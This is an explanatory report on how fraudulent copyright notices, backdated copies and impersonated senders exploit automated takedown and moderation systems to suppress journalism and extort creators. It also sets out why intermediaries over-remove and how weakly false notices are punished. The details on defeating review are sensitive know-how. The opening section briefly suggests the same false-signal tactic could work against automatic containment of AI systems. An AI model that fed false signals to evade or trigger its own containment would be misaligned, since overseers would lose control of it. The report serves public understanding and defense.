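# Turning automated takedown and moderation systems against legitimate targets

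## How automated takedown systems decide

A takedown system is the combination of rules, forms and software that an online company uses to decide whether to remove material, suspend an account or disconnect a website after a complaint or an automated alarm. Social platforms, search engines, web hosts and registrars (the companies through which people register domain names) all run such systems. Lawyers call these companies intermediaries. The systems get pirated films and phishing pages offline far faster than a court could. But someone who wants a critic or a competitor offline can also use false information to get an intermediary to act against them. The same tactic might work on automatic containment, meaning preset rules that pause or shut down an AI system that appears to be acting outside its developer's control.

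In this invented example, Mara reviews kitchen appliances on her own website and writes that a kettle leaks. The kettle's seller pastes her review into an empty blog, backdates the post to a month before hers, and sends Mara's web host a takedown notice, a formal demand to remove material, usually for copyright infringement. The notice accuses Mara of copying. The host's software confirms that the seller has filled in every field, takes her page down within minutes and emails her. Mara responds with a counter-notice, the target's formal request to restore the material. Her page returns two weeks later, after the holiday shopping season.

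### Three parties and five steps

The seller is the complainant, the host is the intermediary and Mara is the target. The host went through five steps. It received a signal (the takedown notice), made a check (whether the fields were filled in), took an action (removal), gave notice to the target (the email) and heard an appeal (the counter-notice). Most takedown and moderation systems follow the same five steps, though some skip one or two.

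The signal can come from software. YouTube's Content ID compares uploads with files that approved rights holders have supplied, and automatically makes a claim when it finds a match. It made 2.5 billion claims in 2025, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025*. Complainants use software too. According to TorrentFreak's *A DMCA "Bot War"*, rights holders reported more than five billion web addresses to Google Search in 2025, close to 10,000 a minute, under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), the 1998 American law behind most copyright takedowns.

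Nobody can read complaints at that pace, so each one gets little scrutiny. TorrentFreak infers that Google's software approves a request unless something is clearly wrong with it. Google removed about 54% of the reported addresses and took "no action" on roughly 3%; the rest were duplicates or pages it had never indexed. The 3% is a poor measure of how many complainants lied, because 3.2 billion of the reports came from a single sender that has a good record and mostly pursues pirate libraries.

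Other services differ a lot in how they handle notices. *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (Urban, Karaganis and Schofield, 2016) draws on surveys and interviews with nearly three dozen services and notice senders. At one large service, as many as fifteen people might review a difficult notice. Four services reported removing everything complainants asked them to. Those interviews are a decade old, and the volume of notices has grown enormously since.

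Intermediaries most easily leave out the step of notifying the target. US copyright law requires hosts to tell their customers about a complaint, but it does not require search engines to do so. In June 2026, Google dropped a story by Press Gazette, a British publication about the news business, from its search results after a false copyright complaint. Google did not notify the publisher, and the editors learned of the removal from search specialists who were following the story (Waugh 2026, *US copyright law has been weaponised to silence reporting around the world*).

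Few targets appeal. *Using experimental evidence to improve delegated enforcement* (Fiala and Husovec, 2022) reviews the research and finds that counter-notices are often sent for under 1% of removed content, well below any plausible rate of mistakes. Targets may not know the law, and sending a counter-notice risks a lawsuit from someone with better lawyers. People who do appeal win fairly often. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that platforms reversed 30% of the 165 million moderation decisions that users in the EU appealed internally. Outside dispute bodies overturned 52% of the much smaller set of cases they closed in the first half of 2025. These figures cover wrong decisions of every kind, and only those that were contested, so they can't be used to estimate how many began with a deliberately false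 complaint.

### Error, false report and forged evidence

An innocent target can lose a page or an account in three ways.

Wrongful claims can result from honest error. YouTube describes a news channel that carelessly supplied Content ID with public-domain NASA footage of a Mars rover, as though the channel owned it. The system then made claims against everyone else who had used the footage, including NASA.

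The June notice against Press Gazette was a false report. It claimed that the site's story copied a Reddit post, but the post was about a different subject. A lie this easy to check succeeds only where the intermediary takes the complainant's word.

An attacker who forges evidence changes what an intermediary's check will find without tampering with the check itself. In 2023, by Waugh's account, people copied articles from the British investigative site Byline Times, posted the copies under earlier dates and then claimed that Byline Times had infringed their copyright. A reviewer who carefully compared the dates would have sided with the people who had copied the articles. Courtney Radsch, a researcher on media governance, told Waugh of reports that American police officers play popular songs during arrests so that platforms' copyright filters will catch any video a bystander posts. If the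 reports are right, nobody has to file a complaint, because the filter correctly detects the song in the video.

Only false reports and forged evidence count as weaponization. Better checking stops most honest errors and crude lies, but forged evidence may pass even a careful check. Mara's seller used both methods, lying on the form and backing up the lie with a false date.

Intermediaries have to guess at the sender's intent. YouTube classes a removal request it rejects as "invalid" if the sender misunderstood the law or left something out, and as "abuse" if its reviewers believe the sender lied about owning the work. Between July and December 2023, 6.48% of requests through its public webform were invalid and 6.17% were abuse. The abuse figure includes only the lies that reviewers spotted.

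Some senders don't fit neatly under either error or weaponization. Automattic's *Transparency Report Update* (2026) describes a monitoring firm whose AI-generated notices led to 838 reports that Automattic, which runs WordPress.com, could not act on because it did not host the material. The firm kept sending them after repeated corrections. Automattic suspects that clients pay such firms by the report. It reasonably calls the practice abuse, but a firm that sends notices without caring where they go is not trying to silence anyone in particular. The practice is closer to error than to weaponization, although it takes up time that reviewers need for genuine complaints.

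### Why intermediaries act first

Removing first and asking later looks reckless from the target's side. From the intermediary's side it is usually the cheaper choice, and a short calculation shows why. Let *p* be the probability that a complaint is true. If the intermediary keeps the material, it risks the cost of wrongly keeping something illegal. If it removes the material, it risks the cost of wrongly removing something innocent. It does better by removing when

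$$p \times C_{\text{keep}} > (1 - p) \times C_{\text{remove}}$$

where $C_{\text{keep}}$ is the cost of wrongly keeping and $C_{\text{remove}}$ the cost of wrongly removing. Rearranged, the rule is to remove once *p* exceeds $C_{\text{remove}} / (C_{\text{remove}} + C_{\text{keep}})$.

Now suppose that an intermediary loses 100 by wrongly keeping a page and 1 by wrongly removing one. Removal is the better choice once *p*, the probability that the complaint is true, exceeds 1/101, or about 1%. If two of a hundred complaints are true, the intermediary loses 200 by keeping all hundred pages and 98 by removing them all, so it does better to remove them all, including the 98 innocent ones.

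This logic is standard in machine learning. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the general form of the threshold and notes that it can be best to act as if the less likely possibility were true. For example, a bank may sensibly refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate. Criminal courts apply the same inequality, but they treat a wrongful conviction as worse than a wrongful acquittal, so their threshold is much higher than the imaginary host's 1%. *Legal Probabilism*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that if convicting an innocent person is nine times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, the probability of guilt must reach 90% to justify a conviction.

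The costs of 100 and 1 are made up, but the imbalance is real, at least in copyright. Most of the evidence comes from that field, probably because copyright law has generated far more data than other areas, as the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2021) notes in its list of studies of over-removal. An American intermediary keeps its safe harbour, a legal protection against the complainant's claim, if it removes material promptly after a notice. If it refuses and turns out to be wrong, it may face damages of up to $150,000 per work. One provider told Urban and colleagues that rejecting a doubtful notice felt like "betting the company". Someone who sends an abusive notice is liable only for harm the victim can prove, and a target who sues the intermediary over a removal has little chance of winning.

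Fiala and Husovec call over-blocking "often a rational choice" under these laws. In a 2004 test they cite, a researcher named Nas posted an 1871 text by Multatuli, one of the best-known Dutch authors, on websites at ten Dutch providers, with a statement that the work was in the public domain. Nas then demanded its removal in the name of an invented rights holder, and seven of the ten providers complied. The test is old and the sample small, but the other field experiments that Fiala and Husovec found had similar results. Their own laboratory experiment supports the view that incentives lead providers to over-block. When they added an outside dispute process whose fees gave providers a reason to avoid wrongful removals, providers made fewer of them and the final decisions became more accurate, largely because the people playing content creators complained more.

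The same arithmetic explains why intermediaries check complaints so little. Suppose wrongly leaving material up costs an intermediary 100, wrongly removing it costs 1, and human review always finds the truth. An intermediary that removes everything without review never loses more than 1 per complaint, so a review that costs more than 1 is never worthwhile. If 70% of complaints are true, removing everything loses 0.3 per complaint on average, so a review has to cost less than that to save money.

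Among other things, the rule leaves out Mara's lost sales, because it counts only the intermediary's own costs. If the law made her host pay for those sales, and that raised the host's cost of wrongly removing material from 1 to 50, the threshold would rise from 1% to 33%.

Reputation also gives services a reason to resist removal requests, even when no law does. Services that depended on loyal communities told Urban and colleagues that they were more willing to push back on bad notices because users who feel mistreated can leave. Fiala and Husovec observe that Google contests many requests under Europe's "right to be forgotten", apparently because gaps in its results make the product worse. So the removal threshold varies between companies, and even between types of complaint at one company.

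The rule does not easily account for repeat abuse. It applies to one complaint at a time, but a successful lie encourages the next one, so wrongful removal causes future harm that the intermediary may not notice. The value of *p* also changes as liars arrive. Elkan proves how to correct a probability when the share of true cases changes, assuming that true and false cases each look as they did before. Liars break that assumption because they study what gets through and copy it. With a threshold of 1%, the correction would hardly matter anyway, because false complaints would have to outnumber true ones by more than a hundred to one before the rule stopped favoring blanket removal.

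### Five tests of how exploitable a system is

A false complaint is worth filing when the chance of removal, multiplied by the value of having the target offline, exceeds the effort and expense of filing plus the expected punishment. Five features of a system largely determine these quantities.

1. Who may file? YouTube offers a webform to everybody and reserves its other removal tools for selected users. In the second half of 2023 its reviewers judged 6.17% of webform requests to be abuse, against 0.96% for the restricted Copyright Match Tool and none at all for the Enterprise Webform. In 2025 the webform's rate was again above 6% and more than ten times that of the other tools, TorrentFreak reports. Some of the gap must come from YouTube choosing trustworthy users in the first place, which is of course the purpose of restricting access.

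2. What proof does the complainant need? An American copyright notice calls for a signature, contact details, the location of the material and some statements of good faith and accuracy. A liar can type all of these. Google does not make complainants prove who they are or that their claim is valid, according to Waugh. Some services are warier of strangers, and several told Urban and colleagues that a notice from a small sender always goes to a human reviewer.

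3. Does action come before review? If a person looks first, the lie has to fool a person. If software acts first, the lie only has to fit the form. An earlier notice against Press Gazette, in spring 2026, accused its reporting of copying an unrelated article in The Verge "word for word". Techdirt's *Someone Filed a Bogus DMCA Notice to Kill a Story* reckons that a ten-second review should have caught it.

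4. How long does restoration take? The most automated services in the study by Urban and colleagues removed material within minutes, while the law makes a host wait at least ten days after a counter-notice before restoring it under safe harbour. Google restored the Press Gazette story sooner than that, but as Techdirt points out, it was missing during what was probably the peak of public interest. The damage depends heavily on the target. A recipe page loses little in a fortnight, and a news story can lose most of its readers.

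5. What does a liar risk? American law lets victims sue over knowing misrepresentations, but the services that Urban and colleagues interviewed mostly thought such suits too slow, too expensive and too hard to win. YouTube closes tens of thousands of accounts a year for attempted abuse of its copyright tools. That would hurt someone with an established channel and barely touch someone who filed under a fake name. On Fiverr, a marketplace for freelance work, Waugh found dozens of profiles selling takedown requests, some for as little as 20 euros each. At that price a buyer could fail nine times out of ten and still pay only 200 euros to hide a damaging story.

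## Fraudulent copyright notices

The freelancers on Fiverr who offer takedown requests are selling notices under section 512 of the DMCA. Congress wrote the section as a compromise that let copyright owners remove infringing copies without going to court and gave online services safe harbour. But a service can't easily tell an owner from a stranger who has filled in the same form.

### What the sender swears to

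Section 512 of Title 17 of the U.S. Code, which covers copyright, requires a notice to carry the signature of the copyright owner or an authorized agent, identify the original work and the material to be removed, and give contact details. The sender must state a good-faith belief that neither the owner nor the law permits the use. The sender must also state that the notice is accurate and, under penalty of perjury, that they have authority to act for the owner.

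The oath covers only the sender's authority to act for the copyright owner. An impostor who signs as a film studio therefore commits perjury, but a studio that knowingly and falsely accuses a critic of infringement for lawfully quoting its clip does not, because it owns the clip. Courtney Radsch told Waugh that false claims are a felony, which is too broad. She also said that, as far as she could tell, nobody had ever enforced the penalty in a case involving journalists.

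A host that receives a valid notice must remove the material "expeditiously" to keep its safe harbour, but the law sets no number of days. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 512 of Title 17*, the required speed depends on the type and size of the service, and a host may always choose to ignore the notice and risk being found liable in court.

After removing the material, the host must promptly tell the customer, who can send a counter-notice. It must include the customer's name, address and telephone number, consent to the jurisdiction of a US federal court, and a sworn statement that the customer believes in good faith the removal was a mistake. The host forwards a copy to the complainant, then restores the material between 10 and 14 business days after receiving the counter-notice, unless the complainant tells the host they have sued the customer. In practice the material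 stays down for two to three weeks, plus the time the customer took to respond.

The target therefore has to swear to the main point in dispute, while the complainant swears only to being the owner or the owner's agent. The target also gives a real address to someone who may have given a false one. A reporter who covers organized crime might reasonably decide that one article isn't worth the risk. But a target who responds is in a strong position, because the complainant then has to go to federal court to keep the material down, and someone who has invented a company is unlikely to do that.

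Several false notices can put a user's whole account at risk, because services must have a policy of closing repeat infringers' accounts to qualify for safe harbour. A complainant can also take a copy of the notice and a sworn declaration to a federal court clerk and request a subpoena that makes the service identify the user. Being identified could harm an anonymous critic more than losing the page.

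### Disappearing from search

Most of the documented campaigns against journalists have targeted Google Search rather than a web host. An article that Google delists stays online, unlike one that its host removes, and anyone with the link can still open it, but people who search for its subject on Google no longer find it. For a person or company that wants to suppress a story, delisting may be nearly as effective as removal.

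Publishers also have weaker rights against a search engine than against a host. Section 512 protects any service from being sued over a good-faith removal, even if the material turns out to be lawful. A host loses that protection if it fails to notify the customer or to act on a counter-notice, but this condition covers only material that a customer stores with the service, not links in a search index. Google acknowledges in its Transparency Report that it cannot always verify a request or notify a site's owner before removing a page, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google’s DMCA Removal System Is Being Exploited To Erase Real Pages*.

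Publishers can sign up for Search Console, Google's tool for site owners, and receive warnings there, but these are unreliable. Search Engine Roundtable reports a rough estimate by Pedro Dias, who used to work on search quality at Google, that a site relying on them will miss about 80% of the notices against it when someone files repeatedly. The other sign of a removal is a line at the foot of the results page, where Google discloses that it has removed something and links to the complaint, but few readers scroll that far.

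Waugh and Search Engine Journal both say the wait of 10 to 14 business days also applies to Google, but the U.S. Code applies it only to hosted material. By that wording, Google could relist a page as soon as it recognized a notice as fake, and would take a risk only if the notice was genuine. Google has relisted some pages within days, usually after the publisher or search specialists complained in public. Dias says the usual wait is two weeks or more, or a couple of months when several notices target the same page.

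### Backdated copies

In November 2023 Tax Policy Associates, a British think tank, published an article criticizing Mogul Press, which it calls a fake PR firm. Someone copied the text onto another website and sent Google a notice asking it to delist the original as a copy. A different company sent a second notice, with nearly identical wording, that cited another copy. That copy's web address contained the date 4 November, nineteen days before the date in the original's address. Tax Policy Associates' *The invisible campaign to censor the internet* (2024) gives both notices and concludes that neither company appears to exist.

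Both senders had used the odd phrase "completely infringing". Tax Policy Associates searched for it in Lumen, an archive of takedown notices maintained at Harvard, and found 180 notices from senders with names ending in "Media Corporation". The notices targeted reports of lawyers losing their licenses, allegations of sexual misconduct, and court records. One targeted a list of lawsuits filed in Harris County, Texas, on 31 January 2022. The supposed original had a web address dated 30 January, the day before those lawsuits were filed.

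As with the Byline Times articles, comparing the two pages only supports the false claim. To catch the forgery, a reviewer has to check an independent record of when each page first appeared or notice something odd about the sender. Google told Tax Policy Associates that it knows about backdating and looks for it. The think tank replied that Google was still accepting notices in which several companies claimed to own the same article, which should be an obvious warning.

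In 2020 the Wall Street Journal found hundreds of cases of this method, according to Harvard Law School's *Shine on*. In one, somebody took over a Colorado woman's abandoned LiveJournal blog, filled it with backdated posts in Russian, and used them to make a copyright claim against a Ukrainian investigation of a businessman with alleged ties to organized crime. Google restored 52,000 links after the newspaper shared its findings.

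Lumen's own researchers have found far larger sets of notices. *A Russian oligarch is still trying to erase himself from the internet*, the third post in a Lumen series, says the first two posts found more than 89,000 notices that "appear to be" deliberate fraud. Many of those notices relied on copies at websites that had since gone offline, while the third post covers a site that was still running.

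The title of that post blames an oligarch, but showing who paid for a campaign is generally harder than showing that many notices belong to it. Tax Policy Associates found several notices that would have hidden news that a solicitor had been struck off. The solicitor, his old firm and his current firm all denied involvement, and the think tank believed them. In its own case, it thinks Mogul Press probably commissioned the notices, but its main reason, that the firm had been talkative and then stopped replying, is weak evidence.

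Someone may also be selling fraudulent copyright notices as a service to many clients. Tax Policy Associates cites investigations by Forbidden Stories and Rest of World into Eliminalia, a Spanish company that used backdated copies on a commercial scale. Tax Policy Associates could not tell whether Eliminalia or a similar business had sent the notices it found.

### Campaigns against newsrooms

In March 2025, the cross-border reporting group Investigate Europe and its media partners linked the gambling firm Soft2bet to more than 100 blacklisted betting sites. *Frivolous Google copyright claims ‘censor’ Investigate Europe gambling exposé* (Peigné, 2025) reports that Google had received more than 50 copyright notices against the stories by June. Some notices cited backdated copies on the blogging platform Tumblr, and the senders deleted these copies once Google had delisted the real articles.

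In 39 of the cases, though, the sender pretended to be Investigate Europe and accused its partners, or others who had quoted the findings, of copying it. The sender didn't need to forge a page, because Investigate Europe had published the original. Its partners were running the same investigation, so comparing the articles would tend to support the complaint. The sender lied about who was complaining and whether the partners had permission, and an email to Investigate Europe would have exposed both lies.

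Google never delisted Investigate Europe's own version, but it removed articles by partners in Malta, Poland, Greece and Estonia from its search results. The partners got their articles restored by filing counter-notices, and more fake complaints followed. Nobody has identified the senders. Soft2bet did not answer detailed questions about whether it knew of the complaints. Google told Peigné that it generally gives information about such senders only to law enforcement.

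In 2024, scores of copyright complaints targeted Maltese journalists' articles about the former head of Vitals Global Healthcare, the company at the center of a scandal over the privatization of three state hospitals. The complaints began in March, weeks before a magistrate's inquiry ended and led to criminal charges against a former prime minister and others. In *Whitewashing the web*, Mallia (2025) describes noticing the removals while researching disinformation about the deal, when she kept seeing notices from Google that some results had been left out. One blog post had drawn at least five complaints under different names. Each sender claimed that the post had copied a different article, so at most one of them could have been right. Mallia does not say who was behind the complaints.

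The two removals of Press Gazette stories in 2026 relied on cruder lies. Accounts of how long the March removal lasted vary, mostly because they start counting at different points. Press Gazette published its investigation of the marketing company Clickout Media on 25 March, and the trade site Search Engine Land followed with its own article on 26 March. Ponsford (2026), in *Press Gazette exposé of parasite SEO firm removed from Google results*, reported on 30 March that both had disappeared from Google. Both were back by 31 March. PPC Land says Google restored them in under 48 hours, but it counts from when search specialists protested. Nobody seems to have recorded when Google delisted the articles, so the Press Gazette story was missing for between one and six days.

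Ponsford reported on 30 June that Google had delisted a Press Gazette story from the previous week about AI-generated sports reporters. The story was back in Google's search results by 2 July. Ponsford (2026), in *Spurious copyright claim sees second Press Gazette story removed from Google search*, names the sender of the claim as DRF Corp. Waugh found that DRF had filed more than 10,000 requests, although he says someone else may have been using the name.

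The March complaint, sent by the "US Hub" of an unnamed private entity, shares a long passage with the June one, including the phrase "copying our entire content word for word, including all images". This suggests that they had the same author or drew on a common template, which would be easy to share. Both targeted stories criticized Clickout Media, so people suspect the company. Even Techdirt, which is openly hostile to Clickout, says it can't be certain who filed the March notice.

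Pages can also be removed from Google's search results without a copyright notice. In 2025 somebody used Google's tool for clearing dead pages from its index to remove a live article about a technology executive's efforts to suppress reporting on his arrest. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Censorship whac-a-mole* lists nine requests against the foundation's own article and 21 against two by the journalist Jack Poulson, all between 7 May and 23 June. Google keeps no record of who uses the tool, so the culprit is unknown. The attack relied on a software bug, which Google fixed, and Google refused another attempt on 1 August. Google can't stop the abuse of copyright notices with a similar fix, because it must accept notices from strangers to keep its safe harbour.

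### Why nobody knows the fraud rate

These campaigns account for a tiny share of the takedown requests Google receives. According to TorrentFreak's figures, Google Search received about five billion requests in 2025, and three senders (Link-Busters, Rivendell and MG Premium) made about four billion of them. The 89,000 notices in Lumen's first two posts would have been about 0.002% of that total if they had all arrived that year with one address each.

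That percentage is a poor measure of the danger to a journalist, because most of the requests concern pirated books and videos. A more useful measure would be the share of notices against news articles that are false. It could be very high, but nobody appears to have counted. The closest figure comes from research, cited by Radsch, suggesting that bogus DMCA requests have targeted a third of journalists who work in the global south or in exile. Even if that is right, it measures how many journalists have been targeted at least once, which can't be converted into the share of notices that are false.

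Fraudulent notices are hard to count from the available records. Lumen cannot verify the notices it holds, and a notice's presence in the archive does not show that the recipient acted on it, because Google sends Lumen copies whatever the outcome. Meta, according to Radsch, does not make its notices public in this way. Google's published outcomes for Search removal requests don't separate fraud from other mistakes, although YouTube counts attempted abuse separately. A forged notice that succeeds presumably counts as an ordinary valid removal.

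Known cases are also skewed toward careless senders and toward publishers with an audience. Tax Policy Associates found its 180 notices because the senders kept reusing a strange phrase, so it would have missed senders who were more careful or wrote each notice afresh. TorrentFreak thinks Google is good at spotting bad requests as long as the targeted site has some reputation, which suggests that small sites do worse. A small site that loses a page is also less likely to make the news.

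Page owners may not notice some removals. About 35% of the addresses reported in 2025 were not in Google's index, and Google blocks such addresses from appearing later. A legitimate page blocked this way would never appear in search results, so its owner would see no sudden drop in traffic.

Google told both Tax Policy Associates and Peigné that it combines automated and human review to detect abuse. It also says it tracks networks of abusers and applies extra scrutiny where appropriate. In a statement quoted by Waugh, it added that the "vast majority" of its removals come from senders with a proven record. Google says it shares notices with the Lumen archive to stay accountable, and without that archive researchers would have found far fewer of these campaigns. Techdirt, a critic of the DMCA, rates Google as much more willing than most sites to reject notices.

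Even if all of this is true, a stranger's notice may get very little human attention. Radsch cites research suggesting that 100 reviewers at Google deal with more than a million requests a day. If they had to read every request, each reviewer would have less than three seconds per request in an eight-hour shift, and the current volume is closer to 14 million a day. The review of the June notice against Press Gazette, whether by software, people or both, missed an obvious lie.

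Language models could make it easier to vary the wording of notices, which would defeat searches like the one Tax Policy Associates ran. There is little evidence that this is happening. TorrentFreak's *AI-Generated 'FIFA World Cup' DMCA Notices Ask Google to Delist Pirate Sites* (2026) describes more than 40 notices sent in the name of "FIFA World Cup", which the detection tool Pangram rated 100% AI-generated. The notices covered basketball and Formula 1 streams as well as football, and demanded the removal of entire domains. TorrentFreak doubts that FIFA sent them and speculates that a pirate site was attacking its rivals. Google does not seem to have acted on them. Detectors make mistakes, so the notices may not be AI-generated. They were also badly written, whereas older campaigns worked with a fixed template.

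### The penalty for lying

Section 512(f) is supposed to deter false notices. Anyone who "knowingly materially misrepresents" that material is infringing must pay the damages, including legal fees, that result when a service relies on the misrepresentation and removes something. But if a service such as Google spots a fake notice and rejects it, the sender owes nothing under this section, because the service has not relied on the misrepresentation.

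Lenz v. Universal is the leading case on what "knowingly" means. Stephanie Lenz sued Universal Music after it had YouTube remove a 29-second home video of her toddler dancing to a Prince song in 2007. In 2015 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, ruled that a copyright owner must consider fair use before sending a notice. Fair use permits some unlicensed copying for purposes such as criticism and news. But the court judged good faith subjectively, so a sender who honestly believed the use was infringing is not liable, even if the belief was unreasonable. A victim therefore has to prove that the sender did not hold that belief or deliberately avoided learning the truth.

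The subjective test mostly protects real owners who are careless or overconfident. People who invent a company and backdate a copy know they are lying, so they would fail even this test, but they avoid liability because nobody can find them.

Automattic v. Steiner is one of the few cases in which a target won money. Nick Steiner, the press officer of a group called Straight Pride UK, had answered questions from a student journalist, Oliver Hotham, and then claimed copyright in his answers to get Hotham's post removed from WordPress.com. Automattic and Hotham sued together, Steiner never appeared, and in 2015 a California federal court awarded them about $25,000, nearly all of it for lawyers' fees. Hotham's share of the damages was $960. He would have had little reason to sue without a company willing to pay for the lawsuit, and most targets have no such company.

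Google brought a much bigger case in November 2023. In its complaint, Google (2023) accused Nguyen Van Duc and Pham Van Thien, two men it believed lived in Vietnam, of creating at least 65 Google accounts to send fraudulent notices against more than 117,000 web addresses. The apparent motive was to get rid of competing T-shirt sellers, according to Techdirt's *Vietnamese Duo Hit With Injunction After 117,000 Bogus DMCA Claims* (2024). TorrentFreak's *Google Wins Lawsuit Against Scammers Who ‘Weaponized’ DMCA Takedowns* adds that the men used made-up names.

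Neither man responded, so Google asked for a default judgment, a ruling against a defendant who doesn't answer. TorrentFreak's *Google Requests Default Judgment Against DMCA Scammers* reports that by then Google wanted no money, only an end to the notices. On 27 September 2024, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California granted the default judgment and issued an injunction in *Google LLC v. Nguyen et al* (2024).

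Google, one of the richest companies in the world, needed ten months to win an uncontested case, which ended with an order for two people in another country to stop. The order may help Google block anything it can trace to them, but it seems unlikely to deter a seller on Fiverr. Search Engine Roundtable, which covers the search business daily, says the problem has grown since the lawsuit, though it gives no counts.

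Prosecutors have stronger tools. Tax Policy Associates argues that filing false notices for profit may amount to wire fraud in the United States and fraud in Britain, and that a client who knew what the service involved could be guilty too. Prosecutors could then pursue clients, who are often easier to find than the people who file the notices. But police would have to be willing to investigate the removal of a search result.

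### What Cox v. Sony changed

On 25 March 2026, the day Press Gazette published its first Clickout story, the US Supreme Court made it much harder to hold a service responsible for its users' infringement. It threw out a $1 billion verdict that Sony and other music companies had won against Cox Communications, an internet access provider that kept serving customers after repeated notices that they were downloading music illegally. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) explains that knowing some customers infringe is no longer enough to make a company liable for contributing to their infringement. The company must have encouraged the infringement or offered a service tailored to it.

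Fear of such liability has been a large part of why providers remove material before checking a notice. Safe harbour is only a defense, so it matters less when providers face less liability. In a separate opinion, Justice Sotomayor warned that internet providers now had little reason to keep following the DMCA. Mass Law Blog applies the ruling to takedowns and concludes that a provider can ignore notices without facing contributory liability, as long as it isn't promoting infringement.

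If that is right, the removal threshold should rise. Suppose the ruling cut an intermediary's cost of wrongly keeping a page from 100 to 10, while the cost of wrongly removing one stayed at 1. Removal would then make sense only when a complaint had more than a 9% chance of being true, up from 1%, and reading the complaint would more often be worth the effort.

There are reasons to expect a smaller change. Cox provides internet connections, and Ochoa (2026) points out in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* that access providers never had to run a notice-and-takedown system, because they have nothing to take down. Hosts and search engines must run one to keep their safe harbour. The Court also didn't change vicarious liability, which applies to a company that profits directly from infringement and has the power to stop it. A host that sells advertising beside its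 users' uploads is more exposed to that doctrine than a provider that charges a flat monthly fee. The law firm Perkins Coie predicts in *Supreme Court Narrows Contributory Copyright Infringement Liability for Service Providers* that most services will keep following the DMCA for the extra protection.

Google was still delisting pages based on strangers' unverified claims three months later, when the DRF notice arrived. One removal doesn't establish a trend, and large companies change their procedures slowly. But the ruling only made it safer to refuse a notice. It didn't make obeying a false one riskier, because section 512 still shields services that remove lawful material in good faith.

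## False claims in YouTube's copyright system

Anyone can send YouTube a removal request under section 512, but these requests make up a tiny part of copyright enforcement there. Content ID accounted for 99.48% of copyright actions on the site in 2025, according to TorrentFreak. A false Content ID claim usually costs the uploader money, while false removal requests can get the whole channel shut down.

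### How Content ID makes a claim

Approved rights holders supply Content ID with reference files, such as recordings of songs. YouTube turns each file into a digital fingerprint and scans uploads for it. YouTube reports that 99.63% of claims in the second half of 2023 came from these automatic matches. Rights holders made the rest by hand, on videos the software had missed.

The partner decides in advance whether a claim blocks the video, runs ads on it or tracks its viewing figures, and can choose differently for each country. Partners chose ads for over 90% of claims in 2025, so the typical claim leaves the video up and sends the advertising money to the claimant, who sometimes shares it with the uploader. However, any active claim blocks a Short (YouTube's vertical video format) that runs between one and three minutes, whatever the partner chose, according to YouTube's *Learn about Content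 ID claims*.

A Content ID match shows that two files sound or look alike, but not who owns the recording. YouTube says it is in no position to decide ownership, and Content ID relies on partners to supply only material they own.

### From dispute to strike

An uploader who thinks a claim is wrong can dispute it, but the partner who made the claim reviews the dispute. The partner has 30 days to release the claim or reinstate it, and the claim lapses if the partner does nothing. If the partner reinstates it, the uploader can appeal. The partner then has seven days to release the claim or send YouTube a formal removal request. YouTube holds the video's advertising money while the two sides argue and pays it to whoever wins.

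A removal request can have more serious consequences than a claim, which normally affects only one video. A valid request puts a copyright strike on the uploader's channel, and if a channel has three strikes at once, YouTube closes it and deletes all its videos. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2019), a digital rights group, lists three ways to clear a strike: the complainant can withdraw the request, the uploader can wait 90 days and complete YouTube's "copyright school", or the uploader can send a counter-notice.

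Partners can schedule a removal for seven days later, which gives the uploader time to avoid a strike by canceling the appeal or deleting the video. An uploader who does neither loses the video and gets the strike, but can send a counter-notice. The partner must then sue or let the video return. In 2025, 10,698 of 2.5 billion claims reached this stage, and fewer than 1% of those led to a lawsuit, or about a hundred at most.

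YouTube screens counter-notices before forwarding them to the complainant. Of those sent over removals in the second half of 2023, it forwarded 21.4% and rejected 75.8%. Some of the rejected ones had no chance of succeeding, such as one arguing that the uploader had credited the copyright owner. But YouTube may also reject a counter-notice from an uploader who has a good case and explains it poorly, in which case the complainant never has to sue to keep the video down.

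### Collecting other people's royalties

The largest known fraud against Content ID involved Webster Batista Fernandez, Jose Teran and their company, MediaMuv. They falsely claimed to own more than 50,000 songs and received about $23.4 million, according to *MediaMuv L.L.C. Principal Guilty of Stealing Millions in Music Royalties* (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Arizona, 2023).

Batista admitted that they looked for Latin American music that nobody was yet earning money from on YouTube and claimed it as their own, according to TorrentFreak's *U.S. Seeks 70-Month Prison Sentence for YouTube Content ID Scammer*. MediaMuv had no direct access to Content ID, so it went through a company that did. TorrentFreak's *Man Pleads Guilty to $23m YouTube Content ID Scam* reports that the men used forged documents, among other things, to persuade that company and YouTube that they owned the songs.

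The scheme ran for almost four years, perhaps partly because it took an average of less than $470 per song over that time. A musician who had never earned anything from YouTube could easily miss a loss that small.

Teran pleaded guilty to conspiracy, wire fraud and money laundering, and in June 2023 a judge sentenced him to 70 months in prison. Batista got 46 months, although TorrentFreak's *‘Lead’ YouTube Content ID Scammer Sentenced to 46 Months in Prison* treats him as the senior partner. TorrentFreak's *YouTube Copyright ID Scammers Must Pay Artists $3.3m Restitution* reports that hundreds of artists came forward and that the court ordered the men to pay $3.3 million in restitution. That is about 14% of what they had collected.

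Nobody has identified most of the people who sent fake notices against journalists. Batista and Teran were easier to identify because they wanted royalties, which had to be paid to someone. The criminal branch of the US Internal Revenue Service investigated them.

### Ransom for strikes

In 2019, YouTube accused Christopher Brady of Nebraska of sending false removal requests against other people's channels and offering to withdraw them for money. He didn't need access to Content ID to send them. One message read, "We striked you. Our request is $150 PayPal, or $75 btc [bitcoin]", according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Settles Lawsuit With Alleged DMCA Extortion Scammer for $25,000*. Paying $150 is tempting for someone who lives off a channel and could lose it after one more strike.

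Two of the targets, known as ObbyRaidz and Kenzo, posted proof of the extortion on Twitter early that year. YouTube removed their strikes and closed the account that had submitted the claims. According to YouTube, Brady submitted more false requests after that, in June and July. Tubefilter (2019) reports that YouTube traced at least 15 identities to him in its lawsuit.

YouTube also suspected Brady of misusing a counter-notice that one target had sent, which gave the complainant the target's home address. Soon afterwards, somebody made a fake emergency call that sent police to the home, a form of harassment known as swatting.

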